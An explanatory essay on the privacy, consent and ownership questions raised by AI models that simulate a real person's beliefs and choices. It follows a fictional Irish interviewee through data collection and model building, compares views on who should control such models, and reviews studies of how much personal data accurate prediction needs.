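# Privacy, consent and ownership in building personal value models

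## What a personal value model is and how it is built

A personal value model is an AI system that predicts what one real person believes, prefers or would choose. Its builder gathers data about that person, such as an interview, survey answers, messages or purchases, into a record. The builder then combines the record with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue any text it receives. Anyone with access to the finished system can ask it a new question and get an estimate of the person's answer. The model's fidelity is how closely these estimates match the person's real answers.

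Survey researchers use these models to test questions and interventions before paying for human respondents. Companies test product ideas and advertising messages on them. Some developers want to give each user an assistant that knows the user's preferences well enough to act in their place. Bioethicists have proposed models that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Several firms sell memorial chatbots, which imitate a dead relative.

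The field has no settled name for these models. Market researchers say "digital twin", which Ray Poynter of the research association Esomar defined, in Research Live's *Terms of engagement*, as "a data-driven model of a real person". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object to the word "twin". Engineers used it for a computer model of a machine, such as a turbine, that sensors keep up to date. They don't confuse the model with the machine, but a grieving son may mistake a chatbot for something of his mother. The paper considers three things "twin" could mean for a person (similar outputs, similar inner representations or similar experience) and argues that current systems satisfy none of them. The objection applies most strongly to firms that promise to preserve someone's "essence". Poynter's definition claims less,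 since it ties the model to the information its owner holds and lets a researcher check the answers against the living person. Some builders also acknowledge the limits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

### Assistants, personas and voice copies

A general assistant does tasks such as booking tickets or writing code, and it doesn't represent anyone in particular. The boundary between a general assistant and a personal value model is not sharp, because an assistant that stores its user's history becomes such a model once someone uses that history to predict what the user would choose.

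A persona stands for a group. In market research, according to Research Live, it represents a consumer segment and is built from generalised data, whereas a digital twin is built from first-party data (data an organisation collected itself). Academic researchers often make personas by giving a language model a short profile (age, gender, race, political orientation) and asking it to answer as someone with that profile would. The model can't distinguish between two people with the same profile, because they get the same prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* that two-hour interviews predicted individuals' survey answers better than such profiles of the same people. Interviews are also less private, because a life story points to one person, while thousands of people can share a short profile.

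*Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) places AI copies of people on a spectrum with four stages. Imitation, the shallowest, reproduces how someone looks or sounds. Simulation models their likely reasoning and preferences, emulation acts on their behalf, and replication is meant to continue their identity, perhaps after death. A personal value model is a simulation, and it becomes an emulation when someone lets it send emails or sign contracts. Systems can move along this spectrum as they take in more data and gain more autonomy, so a person who agreed to an imitation may later find that the system does more than imitate them.

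### Collecting the record

Nuala Keane, a fictional interviewee, is 58 and drives the mobile library in a small Irish county. She has volunteered for a university study that copies the design Park and colleagues used with 1,052 American adults.

A recruitment firm finds Nuala. In the American study the firm was Bovitz, which kept a roster of participants and invited them back for a second round two weeks after the first. A company outside the university therefore knows who Nuala is and that she is taking part before she answers any questions. The firm's information about her is already personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* summarises personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital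 Omnibus* that member states want to keep this definition in a pending reform. Article 4 also distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, who handles them on the controller's behalf. In Nuala's study the university is the controller.

A participant reads about the study and agrees to take part. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Park and colleagues spent more than six months working with Stanford's ethics board on their consent procedure. They told participants that their data would be used in AI models that simulate how they might behave, that personal details might leak as other researchers used the data, and that later models might infer more from it than current ones could.

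An AI interviewer then interviews the participant by voice. The American version had 99 scripted questions, beginning with a request for the participant's life story, and the software added about 82 follow-up questions on average. Each participant's replies came to about 6,500 words. The interviewer used three OpenAI models. One read the questions aloud, Whisper turned speech into text, and GPT-4o either wrote a follow-up or moved on to the next question. GPT-4o based its follow-ups on the latest part of the conversation and running notes on the participant. These notes could include inferences, such as "outdoorsy" from a remark about enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire. The model was instructed not to press participants who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons.

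A university can run Whisper on its own computers because OpenAI has published the weights, but GPT-4o runs only on servers outside the university. Nuala's words therefore reach a third party while she is still talking, before anyone has removed her name.

She says that she stopped going to Mass after her marriage ended, that she was a union shop steward for nine years, and that she had treatment for depression in her thirties. The script includes a question about arrests, her own or those of people close to her, and she describes the night the guards came for her brother, who has not consented to anything.

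Nuala's account includes at least three kinds of special category data, the data that European law protects most: religion, union membership and health. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The brother's arrest is not on the list, though it might be sensitive to him.

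Data minimisation, a general principle of the GDPR (European Union, 2016), is the rule that a holder may use only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The rule is hard to apply to a life-story interview, where the interesting material is often what nobody planned to ask about. Park and colleagues dropped some detailed questions about household spending from their borrowed script, but they did so to fit the interview into two hours and because the answers seemed too specific for many uses.

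After the interview, Nuala fills in questionnaires on religion, politics, family and personality. In the American study, the survey company Qualtrics hosted these forms, so one more company handled part of the record.

Other people are never interviewed. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that market research firms already hold suitable panel data, and that companies routinely collect more through loyalty schemes and customer databases. This data exists before anyone thinks of building a model from it, and the person may never learn that someone has built one.

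### Removing names and storing the record

The university now runs a program over Nuala's transcript that replaces her name with an invented one, as Park and colleagues did with their transcripts. This makes the transcript pseudonymised data, which nobody can attribute to her without additional information, such as the list that matches real names to invented ones. The legal definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Pseudonymisation* entry, also requires the holder to keep that information separately and protect it.

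This is the first place where a stranger could identify her. The program has replaced the name "Nuala Keane" but left in the mobile library, the county, the nine years as shop steward and the divorce. Each of these is a quasi-identifier, a detail that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can in combination with others. One county has very few mobile library drivers, so a neighbour could probably recognise her from a page of the transcript and would then know about the depression. Park and colleagues edited more heavily before they printed an excerpt from one interview, removing the place, the age, the jobs and the degree. The excerpt still mentions a childhood head injury and a later stake in the business where the participant had once worked, and anyone who knew that person might recognise them from these details. The team told participants that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging."

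The researchers keep the list of real names so that they can connect Nuala's second round of answers with her first, and find her record if she changes her mind. Participants in the American study may withdraw at any time, and the team has promised to honour removal requests, as best it can, for 25 years after the study ends. This promise limits anonymity, because a university cannot delete Nuala's transcript on request if it can no longer tell which one is hers.

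Stanford holds all the data from the American study, and participants' consent allows only academic researchers to use them. The team has not released the interviews publicly. Researchers can request the de-identified questionnaire answers and the table of demographic details, and each approved request puts another copy on someone else's computer. Jurcys and colleagues prefer that each person keep the record in their own data store, private by default, and that applications run on top of it there. Nuala would then decide who connects to the store, whereas the university decides in the design she signed up for.

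### Placing the record in the prompt

Jurcys and colleagues leave technical methods out of their definition of an AI twin because, they argue, different methods can reach the same result. The method matters a lot to Nuala, because it determines who receives her record and what she can later get back.

The simplest method is to paste the record into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. Park and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their prompt began "You are simulating a specific real survey respondent", followed by the transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, and then up to four new questions with the options for each. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) used much the same method for brand research with one of Google's Gemini models. Its prompt contained a participant's raw answers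 and an instruction to treat them as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

The prompt gives the language model a long briefing on Nuala but does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Jurcys and colleagues write that Park's team "trained" a thousand twins. That word is misleading here, because the team simulated each person by putting their interview in a prompt, without training a model on it.

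Claude and Gemini run on hosted servers, so the company behind the model receives the record with every prompt that includes it. Park and colleagues took 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Simulating Nuala's answers to the same questions, four to a prompt, would take at least 45 prompts, each containing her transcript. How long the host keeps that text depends on its contract with the university.

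The model is easy to copy because nearly everything specific to her is in the transcript. Anyone who has the file can paste it into a capable language model and have a working simulation of her within minutes. The simulation also improves, without her involvement, when the same transcript is given to a better language model. Park and colleagues recorded their interviews in 2024 and first ran them through GPT-4o; the newer analysis used the same interviews with Claude Opus 5.5. Deletion is also comparatively thorough, because no trace of the transcript stays in the language model's weights once the university erases it, though copies may survive in the host's logs or with other researchers.

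This step can also misrepresent Nuala. Park and colleagues found that the model sometimes takes an answer from the transcript and sometimes infers one from the participant's other statements and general knowledge. It is fairly safe to infer, for instance, that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. But if Nuala never mentioned assisted dying, the model will base its answer on what people who leave the Church and run union branches tend to think, which may not be what she thinks.

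### Retrieving parts of the record

A two-hour interview fits in a prompt. For a longer record, such as twenty years of email, builders use retrieval, because the whole record may not fit and most of it has no bearing on any one question. They split the record into passages and index them. For each new question, a search program picks the few passages that seem most useful and puts only those in the prompt.

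*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) described an influential version of the method, using 25 invented characters in a small simulated town. Each character began as a one-paragraph description. The software kept a plain-language log of everything that happened to a character, then selected entries by relevance, recency and importance. The most common errors included failing to retrieve the right memory and embellishing what was there. Such mistakes harm no one when the character is invented. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) applied retrieval to real participants, supplying passages from each person's own texts to a small language model already trained on the multiple-choice format.

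Suppose Nuala later adds her email to the record, and someone asks the system whether she would support a strike. The search may return three cheerful messages from her years as shop steward and miss the one in which she explains why she quit. The prompt would then give a wrong picture of her, even though every passage in it is genuine.

Retrieval reduces what an outside host sees at any one moment from the whole record to a handful of passages, but over thousands of questions the host sees more and more of the record. The system also has to keep the full record and its index searchable for as long as it runs, and anyone who wants to delete Nuala's data has to erase both.

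### Fine-tuning on the record

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights themselves. Adjusting every weight separately for every person would be expensive, so builders mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a table, *W*, and trains two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with

*W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

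Here *r* is the narrow dimension of the thin tables and *α* sets how heavily the addition counts. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536. The thin tables make up an adapter, a small file that the builder can attach to the base model or remove. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) describes how this saves storage, since everyone shares one base model and the builder stores one adapter per person.

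An adapter seems to learn a person's style more readily than facts about them. *InterviewSim* (2026) trained separate adapters for 100 personalities, on roughly 1,375 question-and-answer pairs each, and compared them with prompts that contained interview material. The adapters matched each personality's style more closely but contradicted the factual record more often. The base model was small, and a larger one might retain more facts. Still, this is a concern for Nuala, because an error written in her style is harder for other people to catch.

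If the university trains an adapter on its own machines, starting from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), no outside company needs to see the record. If it uses a company's fine-tuning service, the company receives the training data and probably hosts the adapter. Either way, the adapter can be copied, and it has to be deleted separately because erasing the transcript doesn't change it.

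Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model on many participants' interviews and answers together, to predict the answers of participants left out of its training data. They did this five times, holding out a different group each time, so each person's data helped train four of the five resulting versions. In a study like that, Nuala's interview would help train a model that predicts other people's answers. The model would have no separate file for her, even under a pseudonym, and the direct way to remove her influence would be to retrain it without her data.

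Whichever method the university picks, the system's answers are new data about Nuala. Park and colleagues let approved researchers see each participant's questionnaire answers and those of their simulation, so a researcher can find where the two differ. A company that has only the predicted answers and never asks Nuala can't make that comparison.

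## Four views on who should control a model of a person

By the end of Nuala's study, the university has her transcript, a survey company has her questionnaire answers, an AI company has received her life story dozens of times, and Nuala has a copy of the consent form. Whether this is fair depends on who should control a model of a person, and writers on the question hold roughly four views. Some would keep the present rules for research, some want firm duties on whoever holds the data, some want Nuala to own the model, and some think that even her full agreement would leave moral questions open. Several writers have endorsed more than one view.

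### Consent, ethics review and restricted access

Many social scientists think the usual safeguards for research on people are enough. Participants learn what the study involves and consent to it, an ethics board reviews the plan, and the university decides which outside researchers may use the data. Park and colleagues used these safeguards in their study.

The argument for this view is that the public benefits. Park and colleagues expect researchers to use simulations to test survey questions and interventions, estimate how a sudden shock might affect people before any data on it exist, and help design policies and products. A health department could test five versions of a leaflet on a thousand models overnight and print the clearest one. Everyone who gets the leaflet benefits, and the risk falls mostly on volunteers who knew about it.

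*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) collects further reasons that other researchers have given for using language models in place of research participants, and argues against them. It reviews thirteen papers and three commercial products that explored this use. Of the sixteen, fourteen mentioned speed and scale, eight mentioned cost, and eight hoped to cover a wider range of people. One team put the cost at about a thirtieth of what they would pay workers on MTurk, an online marketplace where researchers often recruit participants. Agnew and colleagues accept that such savings would matter most to scientists outside the big companies, who have the least money to pay participants.

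Six of the sixteen argued that simulation protects people. One team gave the example of experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal, which no researcher could ethically run on people at risk. Nuala has had depression, and a long series of such questions might hurt her, but a researcher can put them to a model of her as often as the study requires. Most of these proposals used a general language model to play the participant, but the argument is at least as strong for a model of a particular volunteer.

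Researchers may lose some of these benefits if they use short profiles instead of people's life stories. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from profiles make people look too much like their demographic group and too much like one another. Adding interviews and survey answers roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured. A language model given only Nuala's age, sex and county, for example, would probably predict that she goes to Mass. A researcher who collects less to protect privacy may therefore misrepresent the people in the study, especially those who don't fit the stereotype.

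Giving each participant a veto over every later use could also make the sample less representative. Park and colleagues chose their participants to match American adults on age, gender, race, region, education and party. If people could pull out of one study and stay in the next, those with the most to hide might leave most often, and the remaining sample would no longer match the country. On this view, people should decide once whether to take part, keep the right to withdraw entirely, and let an accountable institution decide on later uses.

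Survey firms can use part of this argument, since their panel members have agreed to answer questions. The rest applies less well to companies, which may have no ethics board and may keep their findings private, so that the public learns nothing from them. A shopper whose loyalty card supplies the data for a model also didn't volunteer for a study.

### Duties on whoever holds the data

Regulators start with whoever holds the data. Under the GDPR, a university or company that decides how to use personal data takes on duties by doing so, whether or not anyone owns the data. If Nuala's university passes her transcript to a company that uses it for its own purposes, the company takes on duties too.

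The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on Nuala's attention. The shopper with the loyalty card can't object to a model she has never heard of, but a regulator can still inspect the company that built it. The company is in breach if it had no lawful ground for building the model, even if no customer complains.

Legal scholars have mostly preferred duties to ownership. Jurcys and colleagues, who favour ownership, report that the prevailing opinion in America and Europe is firmly against exclusive ownership of data. Experts at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition argued in 2016 that no legal principle by itself justifies such a right. Delacroix and Lawrence, who proposed trusts to manage people's data collectively, thought ownership "unlikely to provide the level of control wished for".

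One reason to agree with them is that owners can sell what they own. Suppose Nuala owned her model and, short of money, sold it to an advertising firm. An ordinary sale would end her say in what the firm did with it. But if the firm had duties towards her because it held data about her, it would still have those duties after paying her.

Another reason not to treat the transcript as simply Nuala's property is that it describes the night of her brother's arrest. If she owned it, he would have to rely on her goodwill. Data protection law gives him his own claim against the university, because that passage is information about him.

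Privacy organisations tend to think the existing duties are right in principle but too weak in practice. In September 2026, Privacy International answered a British government call for evidence on data regulation and AI with *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. It warned that people are losing their rights to see, correct and erase their data where controllers can no longer tell what personal data they hold or what their systems produce from it. The group also objected that a 2025 British law moved some of the burden in automated decisions from the controller to the person affected.

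Privacy International wants people to have full access to whatever organisations have derived, inferred or predicted about them. For Nuala, that would presumably mean seeing every answer the model had given as her, as well as the transcript. The group also lists behavioural prediction among the uses of AI that the law should prohibit outright. Read broadly, this would rule out personal value models, since their purpose is to predict what someone would choose. The submission is about AI in general, and a narrower reading is possible. But it raises the possibility, which the other approaches can easily miss, that there are some models nobody should control.

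Jurcys and colleagues reply that these laws leave the data where they are. They argue that the large platforms in effect still own the data, while individuals get heavily qualified rights that offer "merely the illusion of control". This objection has some merit, because a legal duty is only as good as the regulator that enforces it, and Privacy International itself complains that holders have lost track of what they hold. It's less clear that ownership would help, because an owner also has to find out who has her data before she can demand it back.

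### Ownership by the person

The lawyer Paulius Jurcys, the ethicist Brian Earp and their colleagues think that Nuala should own her model, morally and legally. They start from an intuition they believe most people share, that personal data belong to the person they come from. A model built from those data gets its value from them. The builder can replace the software (the "shell", in their terms) and still have a model of Nuala, but without her data (the "ghost") nothing would distinguish it from anyone else's. They conclude that she has a stronger claim to the model than the company that supplied the software.

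They also argue from identity, comparing an AI twin in online life to an arm or a face in physical life, because other people will meet the twin and judge the person by it. If a model of Nuala told a neighbour that library users were mostly lonely old women, the neighbour would blame Nuala, not the company hosting it. Nuala would bear the consequences of each new thing the model said, and a form she signed before it existed seems a weak justification for that.

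The third argument is about dependence. People who spend years building up a character in an online game usually discover that the game company owns it and they hold only a licence. Jurcys and colleagues fear the same for models of people. A provider could cut Nuala off from a model she had come to rely on, and perhaps keep running it. They compare the link between person and twin to an umbilical cord, and argue that ownership means little unless the person is guaranteed that nobody else can cut it.

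Finally, they argue on economic grounds that a sole owner has reason to look after a thing, because she gains from improving it and loses by neglecting it. At present a few companies control most personal data under unclear rules, and smaller developers can't get lawful, reliable access. Clear ownership would let Nuala license her data to any of them.

Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, turn this into a proposal they call data dominion. People would have enforceable rights to exclude others from their data, authorise particular uses and share in the money. If an employer made a replica of an employee, the employee would own it, and copying someone without permission would count as identity theft. Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a personal data company, so he has a business interest in people holding their own data.

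The argument from identity has attracted the most philosophical criticism. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a digital double could achieve some of the aims of a longer life, though it may not literally extend the person. Annoni and colleagues think that calling a twin an extension of the self confuses two kinds of sameness. Two children have the same bicycle if each has one of the same model, but they have the same mother only if one woman is the mother of both. Nuala's twin is at most the same as her in the first sense, and it would have to be the same in the second sense to be an extension of her.

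One could argue for ownership without the metaphor, since people own many things that are not part of them. But a model's resemblance to a person doesn't settle who owns it. A personal value model is partly like a diary, which normally belongs to the person who wrote it, and partly like a portrait, which may belong to the painter or the buyer and seldom belongs to the sitter just because it looks like her.

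People can also want much of this control without calling it property. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, bases a similar claim on a person's authority over the use of their identity. In his main example, from *Star Trek*, an engineer who wants help with an engine asks the ship's computer to simulate Leah Brahms, an expert he has never met, from her technical records. He becomes attached to the simulation and later has to face the real Brahms, who is furious. Young argues that "permission to know is not permission to instantiate," so the engineer's right to read her records did not give him the right to simulate her.

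Young treats the right as a presumption, so satire, research or therapy can sometimes outweigh it. The right applies even when no harm follows. If a stranger chatted with a simulation of Nuala for one evening and then deleted it, and she never found out, Young thinks the stranger might still have wronged her, though only slightly.

### Consent and further conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm treat consent as one of five conditions. Under their "minimally viable permissibility principle", making and using a digital duplicate of a real person is permissible when all five hold. The principle covers any partial recreation of a real person that can act to some extent without human direction. Danaher introduced it in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He and Nyholm wanted a principle that most people could accept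 whatever their moral theory.

The first view is that the person must give informed consent, both to the making of the duplicate and to its continuing use. They must know who is copying them and why. They should be able to try out the duplicate before anyone else gets it, and to veto it. They can withdraw at any time, and the builder must ask again before changing what the duplicate does. For Nuala, this would mean spending an afternoon questioning her own model before the university gave any researcher access to it.

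Second, the duplicate must do some good. Danaher and Nyholm require very little, so building a copy of yourself because you find it amusing to talk to is enough. But other people must be able to recognise the good as valuable, which rules out a fraudster's profit.

The third condition is transparency towards anyone who deals with the duplicate. A patient who thinks her doctor is telling her she has cancer will give the news a weight she might not give it if she knew it came from a duplicate. Danaher and Nyholm extend the condition to the copied person in some cases. Someone with dementia might confuse themselves with their duplicate, in which case they shouldn't use one.

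Fourth, someone must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks. By default, this is whoever has most control over what the duplicate does. Danaher and Nyholm think this is the hardest condition to meet. If scientists could copy a person in flesh and blood, they could keep the copy in one place. But a digital copy can be small enough to email, as Nuala's transcript and a prompt would be, and people can duplicate it and pass it on, like a music file, faster than anyone can stop them.

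The last condition is that the situation must not require the real person to be present. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a husband who is too busy to talk to his wife in the evenings and leaves a duplicate to do it. She has somebody to tell about her day, but she wanted her husband to listen. Danaher and Nyholm accept that cultures differ on when presence matters, and that opinion may shift as people get used to the technology.

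Danaher and Nyholm claim only that the five conditions together are sufficient. They allow that some context might excuse the lack of one, as with a model of someone long dead who could never have been asked. Fenwick and Jurcys, who adopt the principle as a baseline, treat the conditions as necessary and write that people should avoid duplication if they are not met. A duplicate that meets all five may still be a bad idea. Danaher and Nyholm think DigiDan, a language model that researchers trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings with his agreement, met the conditions, but they leave open whether it was wise to build it. Dennett himself called for a ban on "counterfeit people".

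Other papers adapt the approach to particular settings. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies the five conditions to duplicates used in Holocaust testimony. *Non-death loss and GenAI* deals with chatbots that imitate people who are still alive but whose families are losing them to illness. It requires consent from both the represented person and the carer, and a demonstrable benefit to both.

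Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), a broader group, tried to find common ground in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. They argue that people should treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts and judge each use by its harms and whether those harms are proportionate. Four values support this judgement: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value varies by context, so authenticity might matter more in a memorial than in a classroom. The framework grew out of a two-day meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to the preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025). The published version has 23 authors, including Nyholm, Jurcys and Earp, so the consensus includes defenders of ownership. However, the consensus is only among those authors, and it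 is broad enough that two of them could probably apply it to Nuala's model and disagree.

These frameworks mostly concern the person copied and those who deal with the copy. Agnew and colleagues object on behalf of people who would otherwise have taken part in research. They think better language models might overcome practical faults, such as invented facts and a poor grasp of minority opinion, but argue that some conflicts would remain however much the models improved.

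A study participant can refuse a question, withhold data, drop out, or report the researchers to a regulator or a newspaper. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with models gives these powers to the developers. They find this especially troubling when researchers propose to simulate groups that science has excluded or exploited, as a remedy for that exclusion.

The other conflict concerns understanding. A researcher interprets an answer partly by imagining being in the respondent's place. Agnew and colleagues picture an alien that wanders into a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two on a seven-point scale of preference for a website. The researcher has no reason to think the alien prefers anything. A language model is less strange than the alien because it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that a researcher can make sense of its answers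 by imagining being in its place, as they can with a person's answers.

Agnew and colleagues were writing about language models standing in for participants in general. The objection from understanding is somewhat weaker when the researcher can call the real Nuala, but the objection from power mostly still holds. Nuala might tell an interviewer that a question about rural isolation was insulting and that he should ask about bus timetables instead, whereas her model will generally answer the question it is given.

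Her consent can't fully repair this either, because part of the loss falls on other people. If a thousand models replace next year's survey, the people it would have reached lose their chance to be heard without having agreed to it. How serious this is depends on how researchers use the money they save. A team that pilots on models and then interviews more people displaces nobody. Agnew and colleagues would accept substitution more readily if participants helped set the agenda and could supervise the models that stand in for them. They would also ask the communities concerned whether they want to give up their part in research, which Nuala can't decide alone.

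### Where the views agree and where they part

Suppose a drug company wants to test advertisements for an antidepressant on Nuala's model. A university that follows the research rules would refuse, because her consent covered only academic work. A regulator would ask what legal ground the company had for using information about her health. Jurcys and colleagues would leave the decision to Nuala, who might agree for a fee. Danaher and Nyholm would also want her agreement, and would then ask what could go wrong and how the company planned to prevent it. Agnew and colleagues would probably ask why the company wasn't talking to people with depression instead.

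None of the four views lets the company go ahead in this case just because it can get the file. All four limit permission to the purpose it was given for, and count leaks and false portrayals as harms. Nearly everyone wants the person's consent before anybody builds a model of them. Data protection law is a partial exception, since consent is only one of its grounds for using personal data. The views also overlap in practice. Fenwick and Jurcys want systems that keep data private unless the person opts in, and note that this fits the GDPR's rule of data minimisation.

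The remaining disagreements turn on eight questions, some about facts and some about law or morality.

1. How much personal data does an accurate model need? The case for collecting life stories weakens if a short questionnaire does nearly as well.
2. Can anyone make the record anonymous? If so, Nuala has much less to fear from sharing it, and data protection duties no longer apply to it. If not, a great deal depends on who gets access.
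3. What can a model infer that the person never said? Nuala can decide what to tell an interviewer, but she may not be able to foresee what a model will work out from it.
4. Can people consent to being modelled, and withdraw? Every view relies on consent to some extent, and the research view relies on it most.
5. What does data protection law already require of the holder, and does it cover the model and its answers as well as the transcript?
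6. Can a person own the model built from them, when it also contains other people's software and other people's secrets?
7. Who may speak or act through the model? An answer to a survey commits Nuala to nothing, but a signature might.
8. What happens to the model after death, when she can no longer consent, object or correct it?

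## How much personal data does an accurate model need?

A life-story interview makes a model much better at predicting some of a person's answers and no better at predicting others. Where it helps, a small part of the interview provides most of the benefit. The university that interviewed Nuala for two hours may have collected more than it needed, though how much more depends on which of her answers it wants to predict.

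### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues compared models built from different records of the same 1,052 people. Their main test measured how often a model chose exactly the option the person had chosen on the General Social Survey. They dropped 27 of the survey's 177 questions because these overlapped with the interview script, leaving 150. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. This test-retest consistency is the usual benchmark for fidelity, since nobody can expect a model to predict Nuala's answers more reliably than she repeats them.

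| Source of the prediction | Exact matches | Roughly, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 89 |
| Model with a demographic profile | 60.4% | 91 |
| Model with a random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 101 |
| Model with a bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 103 |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% | 104 |
| Model with the full interview | 69.4% | 104 |
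| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 109 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 119 |

A demographic profile barely helps a model predict a person's answers. With only the profile, the model gets about two more questions right than it would by giving everybody the most common answer. The interview adds about 13 more, and the interview and survey answers together close roughly two-thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with the profile alone and the consistency of participants' own answers.

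The model did equally well with the interview and with the survey answers. This matters for privacy because the questionnaires, which took participants a median of 55 minutes, don't collect stories like the one about the night the guards came for Nuala's brother. The comparison favours the questionnaires somewhat, because most of the survey answers in the prompt came from the same survey as the questions the model had to predict. Interviews did better on people's background, work, religion and well-being, and survey answers did better on attitudes. A researcher who wants only attitudes could probably leave out the life story and predict about five fewer questions correctly out of 150.

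Park and colleagues also tested the model with 80% of each interview transcript removed at random, the equivalent of 96 minutes out of 120. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. With the profile alone it was 60.4%, so a fifth of the interview gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the whole interview did. The other 96 minutes added three or four correct answers in 150. Personality scores followed the same pattern. The correlation between predicted and real traits was 0.73 with a profile, 0.80 with a fifth of the interview and 0.83 with all of it.

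Park and colleagues suspect that once a model has the relevant information, further detail doesn't change its predictions much. The interviews contained explicit answers to only about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Once Nuala has mentioned her nine years as a shop steward, another ten minutes about the union probably won't change the model's prediction of her views on strikes.

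A 24-minute interview may not be enough, because a random fifth of a long interview contains material from every topic, while an interviewer with only 24 minutes has to leave topics out. People may also say more in the second hour because they have got used to the interviewer. But 24 minutes of carefully chosen material might work better than a random selection. Park and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. A direct test would randomly assign people to short or long interviews and compare the resulting models.

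It's also unclear how much privacy the cut would give Nuala. If she mentions her brother's arrest in a single passage, that passage has a four in five chance of being removed. But she talks about the mobile library throughout, so some mention of it will almost certainly remain, and a neighbour could still recognise her.

The model still reached 68.7% with the bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts of each interview but removed the person's own wording. Its accuracy evidently depends little on the way Nuala talks, so the university could delete the recording and the full transcript once it had a summary. This would protect her from someone who might recognise her turns of phrase, but not from someone interested in her depression, because a summary keeps facts like that.

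Data from other people can also make predictions about Nuala more accurate, but it can't replace her own. The open-weight Qwen model scored 69.0% when it had the interview and survey answers in its prompt, and 75.2% after Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on other participants' records and answers to the same questions. A version fine-tuned with demographic profiles alone reached only 62.2%.

### Choices with money at stake

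The interview didn't improve predictions of behaviour in economic games. Participants played five games for real money, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Park and colleagues measured how far each prediction was from the person's choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 with a demographic profile, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

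So there was something to predict, but either the life story didn't contain it or the model couldn't find it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but may not capture how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The models also played too much like people who care only about their earnings, and richer records did nothing to correct this.

One remedy the team mentions is to add observed behaviour, such as a log of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent. That might work, but Nuala might mind it more than the interview, because the log would record whatever she does on her computer, including things she could choose not to tell an interviewer.

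Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed. The result from the games would not help a company sell simulations, which is some reason to trust it.

### When 500 answers barely help

*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The study included 1,784 Americans who had already spent about 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and background. The team made a digital twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers in the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes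 to hiring by algorithm.

The researchers scored each twin's answer by its distance from the person's own. If Nuala chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chose 6, the twin was wrong by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. Twins with the full record averaged 0.748. Twins with only 14 demographic details averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. The same language model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

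The full record helped more with ranking people than with predicting their exact answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.197 with the full record, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no information about the person. Peng and colleagues explain how the order can improve while the error stays the same. Two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point out, but the full twins have the two people in the right order. Although a correlation of 0.2 is weak, an advertiser could use the ranking to find the most likely buyers, but it's of little use to someone who wants to know what Nuala herself would say.

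In this study, too, much of the record was unnecessary. A summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers did about as well.

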